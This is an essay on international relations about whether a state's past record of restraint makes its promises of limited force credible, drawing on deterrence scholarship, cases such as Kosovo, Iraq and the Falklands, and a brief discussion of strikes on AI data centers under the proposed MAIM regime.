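# Whether a past record of restraint makes future promises of limited force believable

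## The promise to stop and the argument from past restraint

A state that uses military force for a limited purpose usually wants its adversary to know that the purpose is limited. It bombs a target, announces that it will do no more, and may point to an earlier time when it bombed a target and then stopped. The adversary has to decide whether the earlier stop is a reason to believe the announcement. India's strikes on Pakistan since 2016 and the US and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 have raised this question, and a strike on another country's AI data centers would raise it again. Most research on coercion is about how a state convinces others that it will fight. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), observe that scholars have only recently begun to ask how a state convinces others that it will hold back.

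Whether the adversary believes the promise matters because a government that expects more bombs whatever it does gains little by waiting. It has reason to retaliate while its missiles and command posts still work, or to escalate early in the hope of making the campaign too damaging to continue. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), noted that an enemy who thinks an attack is coming anyway has a stronger incentive to do what one hoped to prevent, and to do it sooner. *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* (Myerson 2018) extends the point to demands: an adversary who expects every concession to bring a further demand may rationally prefer to fight now. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) describes earlier formal models in which the danger is greatest when the thing in dispute itself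 affects the balance of power, so that losing it leaves the target weaker in the next round. An air defense network or a uranium enrichment plant fits that description better than empty borderland.

During the Korean War, for example, US forces crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea on October 7, 1950. According to the political scientist Thomas Christensen, whom Cebul and colleagues cite, Mao Zedong took the crossing as proof of aggressive intent and dismissed the American promises of restraint that followed. Mao came to think war with the United States was unavoidable, and China entered the fighting. This is one scholar's reading of Mao's motives, but it shows how a promise of limits can fail even when the state making it has good reason to want to be believed.

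Myerson expresses the deterrent value of a threat as proportional to *p* − *q*, where *p* is the adversary's estimate of the probability that it will be punished if it misbehaves, and *q* is its estimate of the probability that it will suffer the same punishment if it behaves. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, the difference is 0.8. If the adversary then comes to suspect that an attack is likely in any case, and *q* rises to 0.7, the difference falls to 0.2, even though the adversary believes the threat as firmly as before. Reid Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, illustrates the extreme case with the fool in *King Lear*, who is whipped for telling the truth, for lying and for keeping quiet, and so says what he likes.

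### Terms

An assurance is a promise, with or without stated conditions, not to use force or not to use more of it. Restraint means stopping when one could have continued and gained from doing so. A state that stops because it has run out of missiles or targets worth hitting has not shown restraint in this sense.

Credibility is how likely the other side thinks a state is to carry out a threat or keep a promise, so even a sincere promise may have none. Resolve is how willing a state is to risk war or bear its costs to get what it wants. The part about risk follows Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), which takes it from the political scientist Jonathan Mercer. Other scholars put more weight on a state's willingness to endure costs once the fighting has begun.

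*Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) defines reputation as what others believe about an actor's lasting traits because of its past behavior. Since other people hold the belief, a state can have one reputation in Tehran and another in Riyadh for the same conduct. The belief must also rest on past acts. If Pakistan expects India to stop because India is short of munitions this week, that expectation may be sound, but it isn't based on India's reputation. A state's reputation is hard to determine because the adversary's opinion counts most, and Myerson warns that adversaries have no reason to express it honestly in public. Scholars also disagree over whether governments judge one another by past conduct at all, or only by present power and interests.

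### Why a threat needs an assurance

Schelling argued that every coercive threat contains an assurance, because a threat is meant to give somebody a choice. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener also understands that he won't be shot if he stands still. This assurance is harder to make believable for some kinds of threat than for others. Deterrence aims to keep an adversary from starting something, while compellence, Schelling's term, aims to make an adversary do something or stop something it is already doing, often by hurting it until it gives in.

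A deterring state shows that it keeps its word every day that the adversary stays behind the line and nobody shoots. A state trying to compel its adversary has no such daily proof. It tells the adversary to move back a mile, and promises to hold its fire and not to try for a second mile later. The adversary can test that promise only by giving up the first mile. Schelling wrote that such assurances are hard to demonstrate in advance except through "a long past record of abiding by one's own verbal assurances."

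People who argue from past restraint start from that exception, but they usually claim more than Schelling granted. He asked for a long record of keeping promises. A single earlier strike is not a long record, and if the striker stopped without having promised to, it kept no promise either. Cebul and colleagues, by contrast, hold that one conspicuous act may be enough to establish a reputation, though repetition strengthens it.

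A state that has already started bombing is in a position closer to compellence than to deterrence. As Pauly puts it, the side making the threat is now the side that must promise to stop. Schelling saw a further problem, which affects honest strikers as well as dishonest ones. Starting a campaign changes the situation, produces surprises and tempts leaders to revise their aims partway through, so a government that meant its promise on the first night may want something else by the fourth.

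### Three promises that are easy to confuse

"This strike is all we will do" is a limited-aims promise, in which the striker says it will stop once it has hit a named target. The promise does not depend on anything the adversary does. It works only if the adversary believes the striker's account of its own aims. Few governments would want to be held to the words literally, since they would then be unable to respond to retaliation.

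"No more if you do not retaliate or rebuild" combines a deterrent threat with an assurance. The condition about retaliation is fairly clear, because both sides will know within days whether the adversary has launched missiles. The condition about rebuilding is less clear, because rebuilding can go on for years, partly out of sight, and the striker decides what counts. Schelling noted that when compliance takes time, as when an opponent must never resume some activity, the coercer needs a pledge, a hostage or the means to start the pressure again. So the striker keeps its bombers ready to enforce the bargain, but the adversary sees that they could serve equally well for a new campaign.

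The promise of "no punishment if you comply" accompanies a demand that the target has not yet met. Pauly calls this promise coercive assurance and distinguishes it from a promise to defend an ally and from the message "I mean you no harm." A coercer does mean harm if the target refuses, and must convince the target that it will punish refusal but not compliance. The target has to fear being attacked even after it complies, as Libya was. In 2003 the United States and Britain persuaded Muammar Qaddafi to give up his nuclear program, and took pains to assure him that they would not attack him once he had disarmed. Eight years later their air forces helped to overthrow him.

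A record that supports one of these promises may do little to support another. Suppose a state once bombed its neighbor, the neighbor did nothing, and the bombing ended. That history is evidence about the promise to stop if there is no retaliation. It does not show what the striker would have done if the neighbor had fired back, and it does not involve compliance with a demand. Cebul and colleagues are writing about compliance when they say that a state earns a reputation for restraint by standing by the agreements it has extracted and making no further demands. Limited strikes require a wider definition, in which a reputation for restraint is the belief that a state will not press its advantage once its stated demand or aim is met. With this wider definition, it is more important to check which promise the earlier conduct tested.

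### Why strikes on AI infrastructure come into it

AI infrastructure means the data centers, chips, power supply and networks used to train and run large AI models. It became a subject for strategists largely through *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposed a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper argues that no great power can safely let a rival win sole control of superintelligence, defined as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because the rival could either lose control of the system and endanger everyone or keep control and dictate terms. Each power therefore threatens to sabotage any such project. The possible steps escalate from espionage to covert tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, physical attacks on data centers, and then wider hostilities.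 *Superintelligence Strategy* calls physical attacks "likely unnecessary" but keeps them as an option, and it recommends building data centers far from cities in case one occurs. It also aims to confine any conflict to disabling AI projects. That depends on a promise of limited force, because a government whose data center had just burned would have to believe that the attacker would attack nothing else. Analysts dispute whether such a regime would be stable.

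### The argument in five premises

In everyday terms, the argument is that the striker stopped last time, so it will stop this time. An adversary needs five premises to infer the second claim from the first.

1. The earlier stop was a choice. Coercive campaigns end for many reasons, and Schelling listed cost, risk and plain exhaustion among the limits on how long they can last. Yoder makes a related point about rising powers: states with hostile goals often behave cooperatively because others constrain them, and their conduct under constraint is a poor guide to what they will do when the constraint has gone. If the striker had to stop, the episode reveals the limits of its strength at the time and very little about its wishes.

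2. The adversary reads the stop as a lasting trait. Mercer's work, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo summarize it, holds that leaders explain an opponent's retreat in a crisis by the circumstances of that crisis and not by the opponent's character. Mercer was writing about resolve. If governments explain an opponent's restraint in the same way, then even a freely chosen stop will leave their expectations where they were.

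3. The same decision-maker, or one with the same trait, is in charge now. Reputations can attach to states or to individual leaders, and the difference becomes important at a change of government. Cebul and colleagues give the example of Otto von Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and then worked to make Germany known as a restrained power. His successors undid the work. A neighbor that went on trusting Bismarck's record after he left office was trusting the wrong man.

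4. The new case is enough like the old one. Past conduct is informative, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo write, only when the features of the first incident are likely to hold in the second. Their account of the Falklands War contains a warning, again from the study of resolve. Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, looked at Suez in 1956 and at Rhodesia, saw Britain making deals over colonial questions, and concluded that it would not use force over the islands in 1982. Britain sent a task force.

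5. Keeping the record is worth more to the striker than going on. Myerson states the general condition: the benefits of keeping one's word must exceed the cost of doing so. Write *G* for what the striker would gain by continuing, after its own losses, and *R* for what it would later lose because nobody believed its promises any more. A striker that would otherwise prefer to continue will stop only if *R* is larger than *G*. The comparison can change during a campaign, since a target that has lost its air defenses is cheaper to hit again.

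Premises 1 to 4 support an inference about what the striker wants, while premise 5 concerns its incentives. Cebul and colleagues distinguish the two. Past restraint may reveal that a state's ambitions are limited, or it may create a reputation that even an ambitious state would hesitate to lose. A state with limited aims will stop even if no one is tracking its record, so the argument does not need premise 5 in that case. A state that would like to go on might still stop if it expects to need its reputation in the next crisis.

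The difference matters most in a commitment problem, where a state cannot bind itself to keep a deal because it will later gain by breaking it. Evidence about the striker's aims clears up the adversary's uncertainty, but it does not remove that later gain. According to Cebul and colleagues, a reputation might help even here, if it is worth more to the state than what it would gain by breaking the deal.

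The inference about what the striker wants is also less certain than any of the premises behind it. An adversary who thinks each of the first four premises is 80 percent likely to be true, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all four are true at only about 41 percent. This is not the chance that the striker will stop, because if a premise fails, the adversary only loses the record as evidence and has to judge the promise as it would judge one from a state with no history of limited strikes.

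## Past conduct or current power and interests

An adversary weighing a promise to stop may disregard the striker's record and consider only what the striker can do now and what it stands to gain. Daryl Press, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, holds that leaders judge threats this way in a crisis. If they judge promises the same way, the second premise of the argument from past restraint is false, because the adversary draws no lasting conclusion from the earlier stop. The research is almost entirely about resolve, but it also bears on restraint, because a government can gain a reputation for either only if other governments take its record into account.

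### Interdependent commitments

During the Cold War, American strategists tended to believe that what the United States did in one place would change what Moscow expected of it everywhere else. Harry Truman defended the intervention in Korea by arguing that a failure to respond would invite aggression elsewhere. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016), in *What American Credibility Myth?*, recall that Schelling judged the loss of 30,000 American lives there "undoubtedly worth it" for what it taught the Kremlin. They also cite a 1965 Defense Department memo that put reputation at 70 percent of the case for staying in Vietnam. Soviet leaders had the same worry. Mikhail Gorbachev acknowledged that the damage to his country's reputation was among the most important objections to leaving Afghanistan.

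The strong form of this view implies that if the United States gives way to one country over territory in Asia, a different country in Europe will press it harder over an unrelated matter. Deterrence theory doesn't require this. A theorist can believe that observers learn something from past conduct without believing that it outweighs the particulars of the new crisis. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, who defend a weaker version, concede that the strong one won acceptance because its logic was clear and its policy advice firm, not because anyone had tested it.

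### What the critics found

*Peripheral Visions* (Hopf 1994) tested the strong form by asking what Soviet leaders, the audience American leaders had most in mind, learned from US conduct in the Third World between 1965 and 1990. Moscow's side gained ground in Vietnam, Angola, Ethiopia, Nicaragua and elsewhere. If commitments were interdependent, these gains should have led Soviet leaders to expect American weakness in Europe and East Asia, but Hopf found that they drew no such conclusion. The United States had often fought in poor countries more to impress Moscow than to protect anything it valued there, and Hopf called the policy unnecessary and counterproductive. Hopf did count the Middle East from 1967 to 1980 as a success for deterrence, though one that called for a broader theory. Later critics took up the narrower finding that Soviet leaders did not apply lessons from the periphery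 to the places that mattered most to both sides.

Press studied leaders during crises. His doctoral thesis (2001) compared two hypotheses, which his book *Calculating Credibility* (2005) renamed "past actions" theory and "current calculus" theory. Past actions theory holds that leaders judge an enemy's credibility by its history of keeping or breaking commitments. Current calculus theory holds that leaders ignore this history and consider whether the enemy has the power to carry out its threat and enough at stake to want to. *What causes credibility?* gives the strictest version of this condition, that threats are credible if and only if they promote substantial interests and have sufficient power behind them.

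If current power and interests determine credibility, people will believe the threats of a state that has often bluffed once its power and stakes are large enough, and they will doubt a state that has always kept its word when the military balance turns against it. The minutes of crisis meetings should also contain much about divisions, missiles and stakes, and little about the enemy's past conduct. Press limits the claim to crises. In a comment to *The Atlantic*, reproduced in *Daryl Press in “The Atlantic”* (Marquez, 2014), he said that power and interests drive credibility "at least during crises."

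The confrontations over Berlin and Cuba are a good test of the two theories. Between 1958 and 1962 the Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and then backed down, while its military power grew. Past-actions theory implies that Western governments should have taken each new threat less seriously than the one before. Press found from American and British archives that Soviet credibility rose over the period, and that officials did not refer to earlier unfulfilled threats when they judged new ones.

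The case of Germany is harder for Press because Hitler said in 1939, "Our enemies are worms. I saw them in Munich," which sounds very much like an inference from past conduct. But Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, found that German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favored the Allies, and dismissed them once it favored Germany. The National Interest's *American 'Credibility'* quotes the remark but sides with Press, on the ground that estimates of the balance drove much of the reasoning of Hitler and his generals. The remark is still hard to reconcile with a theory in which past conduct plays no part, since the other evidence shows at most that Hitler had other sufficient reasons to dismiss the threats.

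In a passage from his book quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”*, Press also observes that leaders take care to keep their own commitments because they assume the enemy is watching, yet pay no attention to whether the enemy keeps its own. American and British officials worried constantly about their own reputation but ignored the Soviet Union's.

This matters for the fifth premise of the argument from past restraint, which compares the striker's gain from continuing (*G*) with its later loss from not being believed (*R*). If governments ignore each other's records, *R* is close to zero. A striker that wrongly believes *R* is large may still stop, and an adversary that knew about the mistake could rely on it. The adversary would have to be careful, because the officials in Press's archives feared looking weak, and a leader with that fear may prefer to keep bombing.

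### Why interests and reputation are hard to separate

In their 2015 reply, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo start by asking how anyone knows what another state's interests are. Analysts can observe part of a state's power, for example by counting its aircraft. But how much a government cares about an island, or how many deaths it would accept to hold it, is private information, and the government has reasons to exaggerate. Resolve depends on how much the state values what is at stake and how heavily it weighs the losses from fighting.

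Past behavior is one of the few sources of evidence about a state's interests. Suppose an adversary thinks that a state's resolve is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and makes a demand that only a state above 40 would resist. The adversary expects resistance with a probability of 60 percent. If the state gives way, its resolve must be below 40, and the adversary can repeat the demand under the same conditions without expecting resistance. A larger demand, which any state above 20 would resist, carried an 80 percent risk of resistance before the state gave way and carries a 50 percent risk afterwards. The numbers are invented, but formal models of reputation work this way, and in all of them the past act changes behavior by changing an estimate of interests.

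It follows that treating reputation and interests as competing explanations is a mistake. Suppose a leader concluded years ago, from watching Britain, that it cares little about its remaining colonies. In a meeting, the leader will say that Britain has no great interest at stake, and a historian who reads the minutes will classify this as a judgment about interests, although it came from Britain's past conduct. Press accepts that if a leader used an adversary's history of keeping commitments to assess its interests or power, that would be evidence that reputations matter. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo complain that in his case studies he mostly looks for leaders who justify a prediction by citing a past crisis, and pays much less attention to whether past conduct shaped leaders' views of an adversary's interests or power.

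The rest of the reply concerns timing. Once a crisis begins, both sides receive much new information from negotiations, troop movements and public statements. Their estimates already reflect what they knew from earlier years, so they have no reason to go over it again. The influence of past conduct should therefore be easiest to see before the crisis, in the decision whether to start one. Scholars use "general deterrence" for success at this stage and "immediate deterrence" for persuading an opponent to back off during a confrontation. Reputation also affects demands, because a challenger asks for more from a state it thinks irresolute. The state may resist the larger demand, so a count of who won each crisis can miss reputation's effect altogether.

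Argentina's decision to invade the Falklands in 1982 shows both points. Before the landing, Costa Méndez reasoned from Britain's conduct over Suez and Rhodesia, where he believed it had abandoned 600,000 of its own subjects. In the weeks when the British task force was sailing south, Argentine representatives repeatedly said that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight for them. A researcher who studied only those weeks would find much evidence about interests and no direct evidence of reputation. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo suggest that if Britain had stood firm in the earlier cases, Argentina's hesitant leaders might never have invaded.

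That last suggestion is a guess about what might have happened. The junta also drew the wrong conclusion from the record it consulted, partly because the British did not think of the Falklands as a colony in the way Argentina did.

The argument risks making Press's view impossible to confirm. If every statement about interests might reflect a forgotten lesson from the past, no archive could show that reputation was absent. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo avoid this problem by making a prediction that could fail: states that have recently backed down should face more new challenges than similar states that have not.

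### The test on disputes since 1816

They tested it on a standard data set of militarized disputes, which lists 2,332 threats, shows of force, border violations and clashes between states from 1816 to 2001. The unit of analysis is a directed pair of states in a given year, so Argentina as a possible challenger of Britain is a separate case from Britain as a possible challenger of Argentina. The direction matters because a leader who has just backed down may pick a fight to repair the damage, and researchers using an undirected count would mistake that fight for a challenge by somebody else.

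In this coding, a state acquired a bad reputation if it yielded in a dispute without using force. The variable is 1 in the year after the state yielded and falls by 0.1 each year until it reaches zero. The ten-year decline is an assumption, but the results held when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tried other rates. They also controlled for the balance of power, distance, alliances, democracy, great-power status and the number of the possible target's recent disputes. The last control matters because a state that is often in disputes will yield more often and attract more challenges, regardless of its reputation. Without that control, a state that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a challenge. The table gives their main results.

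| Comparison | Chance of facing a new dispute |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against no yielding in ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the state it yielded to | About 60 percent higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, new territorial disputes only | More than fifteen times as high |
| No military victory in ten years, against a victory last year | 50 percent higher |

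The drop from more than double to about 60 percent means that outsiders learn from a dispute, but less than the opponent does. Similarly, yielding over other matters had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, and that effect fell just short of statistical significance. Past conduct seems to count most when the same kind of issue comes up again. A change of leader made no detectable difference. Having yielded has a slightly larger effect than moving from a pair of states with one full autocracy to a pair of full democracies, but a smaller effect than many of the variables that measure power and position. These figures are all relative. Most pairs of countries are very unlikely to have a dispute in any given year, so even fifteen times that chance may still be small.

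Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, a political scientist who sides with the skeptics, objected in War on the Rocks' *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016) that the study measures outcomes and not beliefs. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo define reputation as what others perceive, but their models relate whether a state yielded or won to whether it was challenged later. On this reading, they have found only that states that are good at winning disputes end up in fewer of them. Attributing that pattern to reputation requires assuming that observers all saw the same outcome, drew the same lesson and applied it in the same way for years, yet governments often can't agree on who won.

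The objection has some merit, because a declining state may yield as it grows weaker and then attract challengers for the same reason, without anyone consulting its record. The controls for power reduce this worry, as does a version of the model that compares each pair of states only with itself over time and still finds an effect of yielding. Neither removes it, because the index of power is rough and might miss a loss of will or readiness. But the skeptics' account has trouble explaining the difference between territorial and other disputes. If general weakness were attracting the challengers, it should matter little what the state had yielded over.

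Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's study is also less informative about limited strikes. They deliberately counted only the clearest outcomes, yielding without a fight and fighting to victory. They left out stalemates, compromises and defeats because observers could take these as signs of either resolve or a lack of it. Egypt, for example, lost the 1973 war militarily but came out of it looking more determined. Many short air campaigns end with both governments claiming success, so they fall among the outcomes the study excludes.

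### American threats since 1945

*It is Time to Drive a Stake into the Heart* (Pfundstein Chamberlain, 2016) opened an exchange in *War on the Rocks*, an online magazine about national security, that Pfundstein Chamberlain's rejoinder closed two weeks later. The article covers every international crisis from 1945 to 2007 that involved the United States and examines American threats meant to make a state change what it was already doing. The United States carried out every such threat that the target defied. If a record of following through makes threats effective, these threats should have worked better as the record lengthened. Instead, targets gave in during 55 percent of the Cold War crises in which the United States made such a threat, and during 25 percent of those after 1990.

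The same pattern appeared within single countries, in Iraq and Libya. The United States fought Iraq in 1991, but afterward it could not get weapons inspectors admitted by threats alone, or make Saddam Hussein give way in 2003. It bombed Libya in 1986, but Qaddafi defied it again in 2011.

The two percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The United States threatened different governments after 1990, more often and over different things, so the fall may reflect harder cases. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo add that a study of crises can't count the challenges that a good reputation prevented. Their better argument is about Iraq. Pfundstein Chamberlain had written that Saddam expected an attack in 2003 but doubted that the United States had the resolve to do what was needed to overthrow him. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo trace that doubt to past American conduct. Saddam cited the American departure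 from Lebanon after the deaths of marines there in 1983. He also had in mind the decision not to march on Baghdad in 1991, the withdrawal from Somalia, and the reluctance to risk casualties over Kosovo in 1999.

By the time of the rejoinder, the two sides agreed more than their titles suggest. In War on the Rocks, Pfundstein Chamberlain agrees that Saddam considered America's past performance, and she distinguishes three things that scholars lump together as resolve: the will to start military action, the will to bear its costs, and the will to inflict violence on the opponent. Saddam thought the United States had plenty of the first but too little of the other two. A perfect record of carrying out threats did not change his mind, because his doubts were about what would happen after military action began.

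Saddam therefore took the American halt in 1991 as a sign that Americans would not accept heavy losses. Nothing in this account suggests that he took it as a sign that their aims were modest.

Slobodan Milosevic seems to have reasoned similarly. Harvey and Mitton (2015), in *Fighting for Credibility*, argue that Serbian leaders learned from years of missed deadlines and short air campaigns. In August 1995 NATO began bombing Bosnian Serb forces to press three demands, then paused after two days. The Serb commander, Ratko Mladic, accepted two of them but would not withdraw his heavy weapons from around Sarajevo. He agreed only after NATO had resumed bombing and continued for more than a week. Three years later, when the American envoy Richard Holbrooke warned Milosevic of massive bombing over Kosovo, Milosevic answered that he was sure it would be "very polite," but NATO went on to bomb for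 78 days.

The Kosovo case is about as close as research on resolve comes to the subject of limited force. Milosevic looked at a record of limited bombing, expected more of the same, and was wrong. The evidence that he used this record is fairly good, since it includes his own words to Western officials. Harvey and Mitton accept that he had other reasons to hold out, including Kosovo's symbolic importance, pressure at home and Russian obstruction at the United Nations.

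They argue more broadly that the critics' lessons from great-power crises before 1914, or from confrontations between two nuclear-armed rivals, may not apply when a superpower threatens a much smaller state. They also accuse Press, Hopf and Mercer, who reached a similar conclusion from psychology, of refuting a theory that nobody holds, in which the last crisis settles what everyone expects in the next. That charge is slightly overstated, because Cold War officials sacrificed lives on the basis of a very similar theory. It is fairer to academic deterrence theorists, who had long treated reputation as one influence among several.

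### What people attend to when asked

Experiments can measure belief more directly than archives or counts of disputes. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019) gave American citizens descriptions of two unnamed countries in a crisis and randomly varied the countries' features to isolate each one's effect on people's judgments. The respondents relied heavily on military capabilities, stakes, signals sent during the crisis, and past actions. This counts against a strict version of current-calculus theory, under which past actions should make no difference. The study also included a group of elite decision makers, who agreed with the public about signals and about democracies, which both groups saw as less resolved than autocracies. Those points of agreement do not include past actions, on which Press and his opponents differ. Also, a person given a short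 list of facts that includes one about history is likely to use it, while a minister with a thick intelligence file may not.

A survey about a real country produced results closer to Press's view. Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, questioned 13,051 people in 11 countries around China in 2022. Each respondent read about a deadly accident between government ships or border patrols, after which China demanded the arrest of the other side's commander and privately threatened force. Respondents then estimated how likely China was to use force, to impose economic punishment and to back down. On average, they put the chance of force at 64.2 percent.

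The results for power and stakes fit what Press would expect. People who considered China militarily strong put the chance of force at 65.5 percent, against 59.8 percent among other respondents. Respondents in Australia, New Zealand and Singapore, which have less at stake than China because they claim no territory or resources in the disputed waters, gave estimates nearly four points higher after Chubb and colleagues adjusted for other differences. Past conduct made no visible difference. People in India, Vietnam and the Philippines, against which China has used force or seized territory, did not think it more willing to fight than people elsewhere did. Nor did respondents think economic punishment more likely than force, at 64.4 percent, even though China has punished many countries economically in recent years and has not fought a large war for decades.

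This is a rather weak test of reputation because it compares three countries with eight, and those countries differ in many other ways. China fought India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979, and clashed with Vietnam at sea in 1988. These conflicts all fall far outside the ten-year window that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used. But China's more recent moves on the Indian border fall inside it, and Indian respondents gave the lowest estimate, 57.9 percent.

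The survey's more original result is that dislike of China predicted respondents' estimates of what it would do about as strongly as perceived power did. Respondents who felt coldly toward China put the chance of force at 68.1 percent and the chance that China would back down at 41.1 percent. Those with warm feelings put them at 61.3 and 55.1 percent. The survey can't show which came first, since people may dislike China because they think it will fight. Either way, neither current-calculus theory nor its rivals can easily explain this result, and it is discouraging for a government that hopes its enemies will judge its conduct dispassionately.

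### Where the two sides stand

The strong Cold War claim has few defenders left. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo accept that power and interests weigh heavily during crises, and that what the United States sacrificed in Korea would be far too much today if reputation were the only gain. Harvey and Mitton call it foolish to fight solely for a reputation. On the other side of the debate, according to War on the Rocks, Pfundstein Chamberlain concedes that few states would take American demands seriously if the United States never followed through on anything. In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler reviewed several newer books and saw them as a step toward consensus that reputation matters under conditions scholars can specify. One of the reviewers had helped to build that consensus, and not all scholars share it. The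 reviewers also criticize the new work for saying too little about the psychology of the people who judge reputations, and for focusing on resolve at the expense of other kinds of reputation.

The remaining disagreement is about what a record adds for a leader who already has a good view of the other side's forces and stakes. Press argues that it adds nothing, or at least nothing that shows up when the leader decides. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that the leader's view of the stakes came partly from the record. They also disagree about evidence. Press looks for leaders who cite the past, while his opponents accept a pattern in who gets challenged, and neither kind of evidence would require the other side to concede.

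The two positions often lead to the same forecast for a government deciding whether to believe that a bombing campaign will end. If the striker has run low on munitions and has hit everything it cared about, Press's method and the historical one both predict a stop. They diverge when the striker could easily continue and nobody outside its cabinet knows whether it wants to. The adversary then can't infer from current power and interests that the striker will stop. If Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo are right, the adversary could still learn something from an earlier stop, provided that stop was recent and involved the same opponent and much the same issue.

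## How a reputation for restraint differs from a reputation for resolve

A government that hears a threat wants to know whether the other side will fight if refused, while one that hears a promise to stop wants to know whether the other side will leave it alone if it complies or holds its fire. Nearly all the evidence about past conduct comes from studies of threats, which isn't enough to settle how governments judge promises, because military strength makes a state's threats more believable and its promises less so.

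### What strength does to a promise

Cebul and colleagues argue that a state likely to win a war is more willing to fight over its present demand, so the target takes its threat seriously. But such a state is also more willing to threaten war again later over something else, so the target doubts that one concession will be the last. Cebul and colleagues do not say which effect is larger, and in their theory more power may help or hurt a coercer, depending on the crisis.

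A small calculation shows how this can happen. As before, *p* is the probability of punishment that the target expects if it refuses, and *q* is the probability it expects if it complies. Suppose the target loses *C* by complying and *L* if it is punished. On average it then loses *pL* if it refuses and *C* + *qL* if it complies, so it does better to comply only if (*p* − *q*)*L* is larger than *C*. Let *C* be 30 and *L* be 100. Against a moderately strong state, with *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.1, (*p* − *q*)*L* is 40 and the target complies. If the state grows stronger, so that *p* rises to 0.8 and *q* to 0.6, (*p* − *q*)*L* falls to 20 and the target refuses, although it believes the threat more than before. A reputation for restraint that lowered *q* to 0.3 and left *p* at 0.8 would raise (*p* − *q*)*L* to 50, and the target would comply.

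These numbers are invented, but the same formula shows why a frightening threat can work with little assurance. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.6, doubling *L* to 200 brings the left side back to 40. Pauly argues that the worse the punishment for refusal, the more risk a target will accept of suffering even after it complies. Iran cut back its work on nuclear weapons in 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, although the United States had made no attempt to reassure it. When asked what Iran should learn from the war, a senior Bush administration official had replied, "Take a number." Pauly considers the concession partial, because the program moved underground and into activities that Iran could more easily deny. Even so, the case counts against the view that a coercer gets nothing without offering assurances.

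If governments judged promises the way Press's current-calculus theory says they judge threats, a strong state with something to gain by continuing its strikes could not make a believable promise to stop. But the theory could hold only for threats. Cebul and colleagues argue that even if power matters more than a reputation for resolve, a powerful state still needs a reputation for restraint, because its power makes its assurances harder to believe. Press searched the archives on Berlin and Cuba for judgments about whether the Soviet Union would fight, so his evidence can't settle whether the theory also applies to promises.

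Resolve is also easier to demonstrate than restraint. Yoder points out that a leader can make a threat more credible by making it in public, because voters may punish a leader who backs down. A truly resolved leader risks nothing by doing this, since such a leader never backs down. Voters have less reason to punish a leader who breaks a promise to an enemy, and Yoder cites experiments in which they punished this less than backing down from a threat, or not at all. But Cebul and colleagues cite a study in which leaders were punished at home for entering a conflict after promising to stay out.

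Proving restraint tends to be risky even for a state that means well. In Yoder's account, a state that forgoes an easy gain in power makes itself less secure against the adversary and against third parties. A striker with modest aims may therefore have good military reasons to destroy one more missile site, and the target can't easily distinguish it from a striker with larger aims. This problem grows during a successful air campaign, which strengthens the striker by the day. According to Yoder, as a state gains strength, its threats become more believable and its cooperative gestures less believable.

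Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus, in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, conclude from a formal model that threats are widely useful, while assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. A promise to keep a strike limited therefore matters mainly when the target is able to retaliate and would do so if it expected more strikes.

### Restraint, honesty and violence

Reputations for honesty and for violence are easy to mistake for a reputation for restraint. According to Cebul and colleagues, the political scientist Anne Sartori argues that governments take one another's diplomatic statements seriously because each wants to be believed in later disputes, and a government caught bluffing is less likely to be. Mark Crescenzi, who studied reputations for violence, holds that past conflicts suggest a state is hostile or bad at managing crises, which makes others less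 willing to trust it or compromise with it. States with such a reputation are more likely to become involved in new militarized disputes. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo note that researchers have found evidence of both kinds of reputation.

A state can have any of these reputations without the others. Cebul and colleagues give the example of a state that other governments have caught bluffing but that has kept every formal agreement it made. This state is dishonest about its threats but restrained in its conduct. A state that announces it will conquer its neighbor, and then does, has been honest but has shown no restraint.

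Suppose a state has bombed its neighbor four times in ten years, and each time it named one target, hit it and stopped. The neighbor has reason to think that the state uses force readily, describes its aims truthfully and stops when it has achieved them. In the next crisis, the neighbor may expect the state to bomb it again and then stop. If Crescenzi is right, the four strikes have made a fifth more likely, even though stopping each time has made the state's promise to stop more believable.

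Cebul and colleagues expect the credibility of threats and assurances to rise and fall together only when the same trait, such as a general sense of honor, supports both. A government that believes its adversary always keeps its word will fear the adversary's threats and trust its promises. Otherwise, a state could have a poor reputation for carrying out threats and a good one for keeping agreements.

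### Why weak states resist strong ones

Pauly reports that stronger states have achieved their aims in only 36 percent of attempts to make a target do something by threatening it. For the United States, different counts put the rate at 18, 29 or 31 percent. In *Goliath's Curse*, Todd Sechser (2010) argues that a target that gives in acquires a reputation for giving in, which harms it when the challenger is likely to return. A challenger could make up for this harm by asking for less or offering something in exchange, but strong challengers tend to underestimate it and offer too little.

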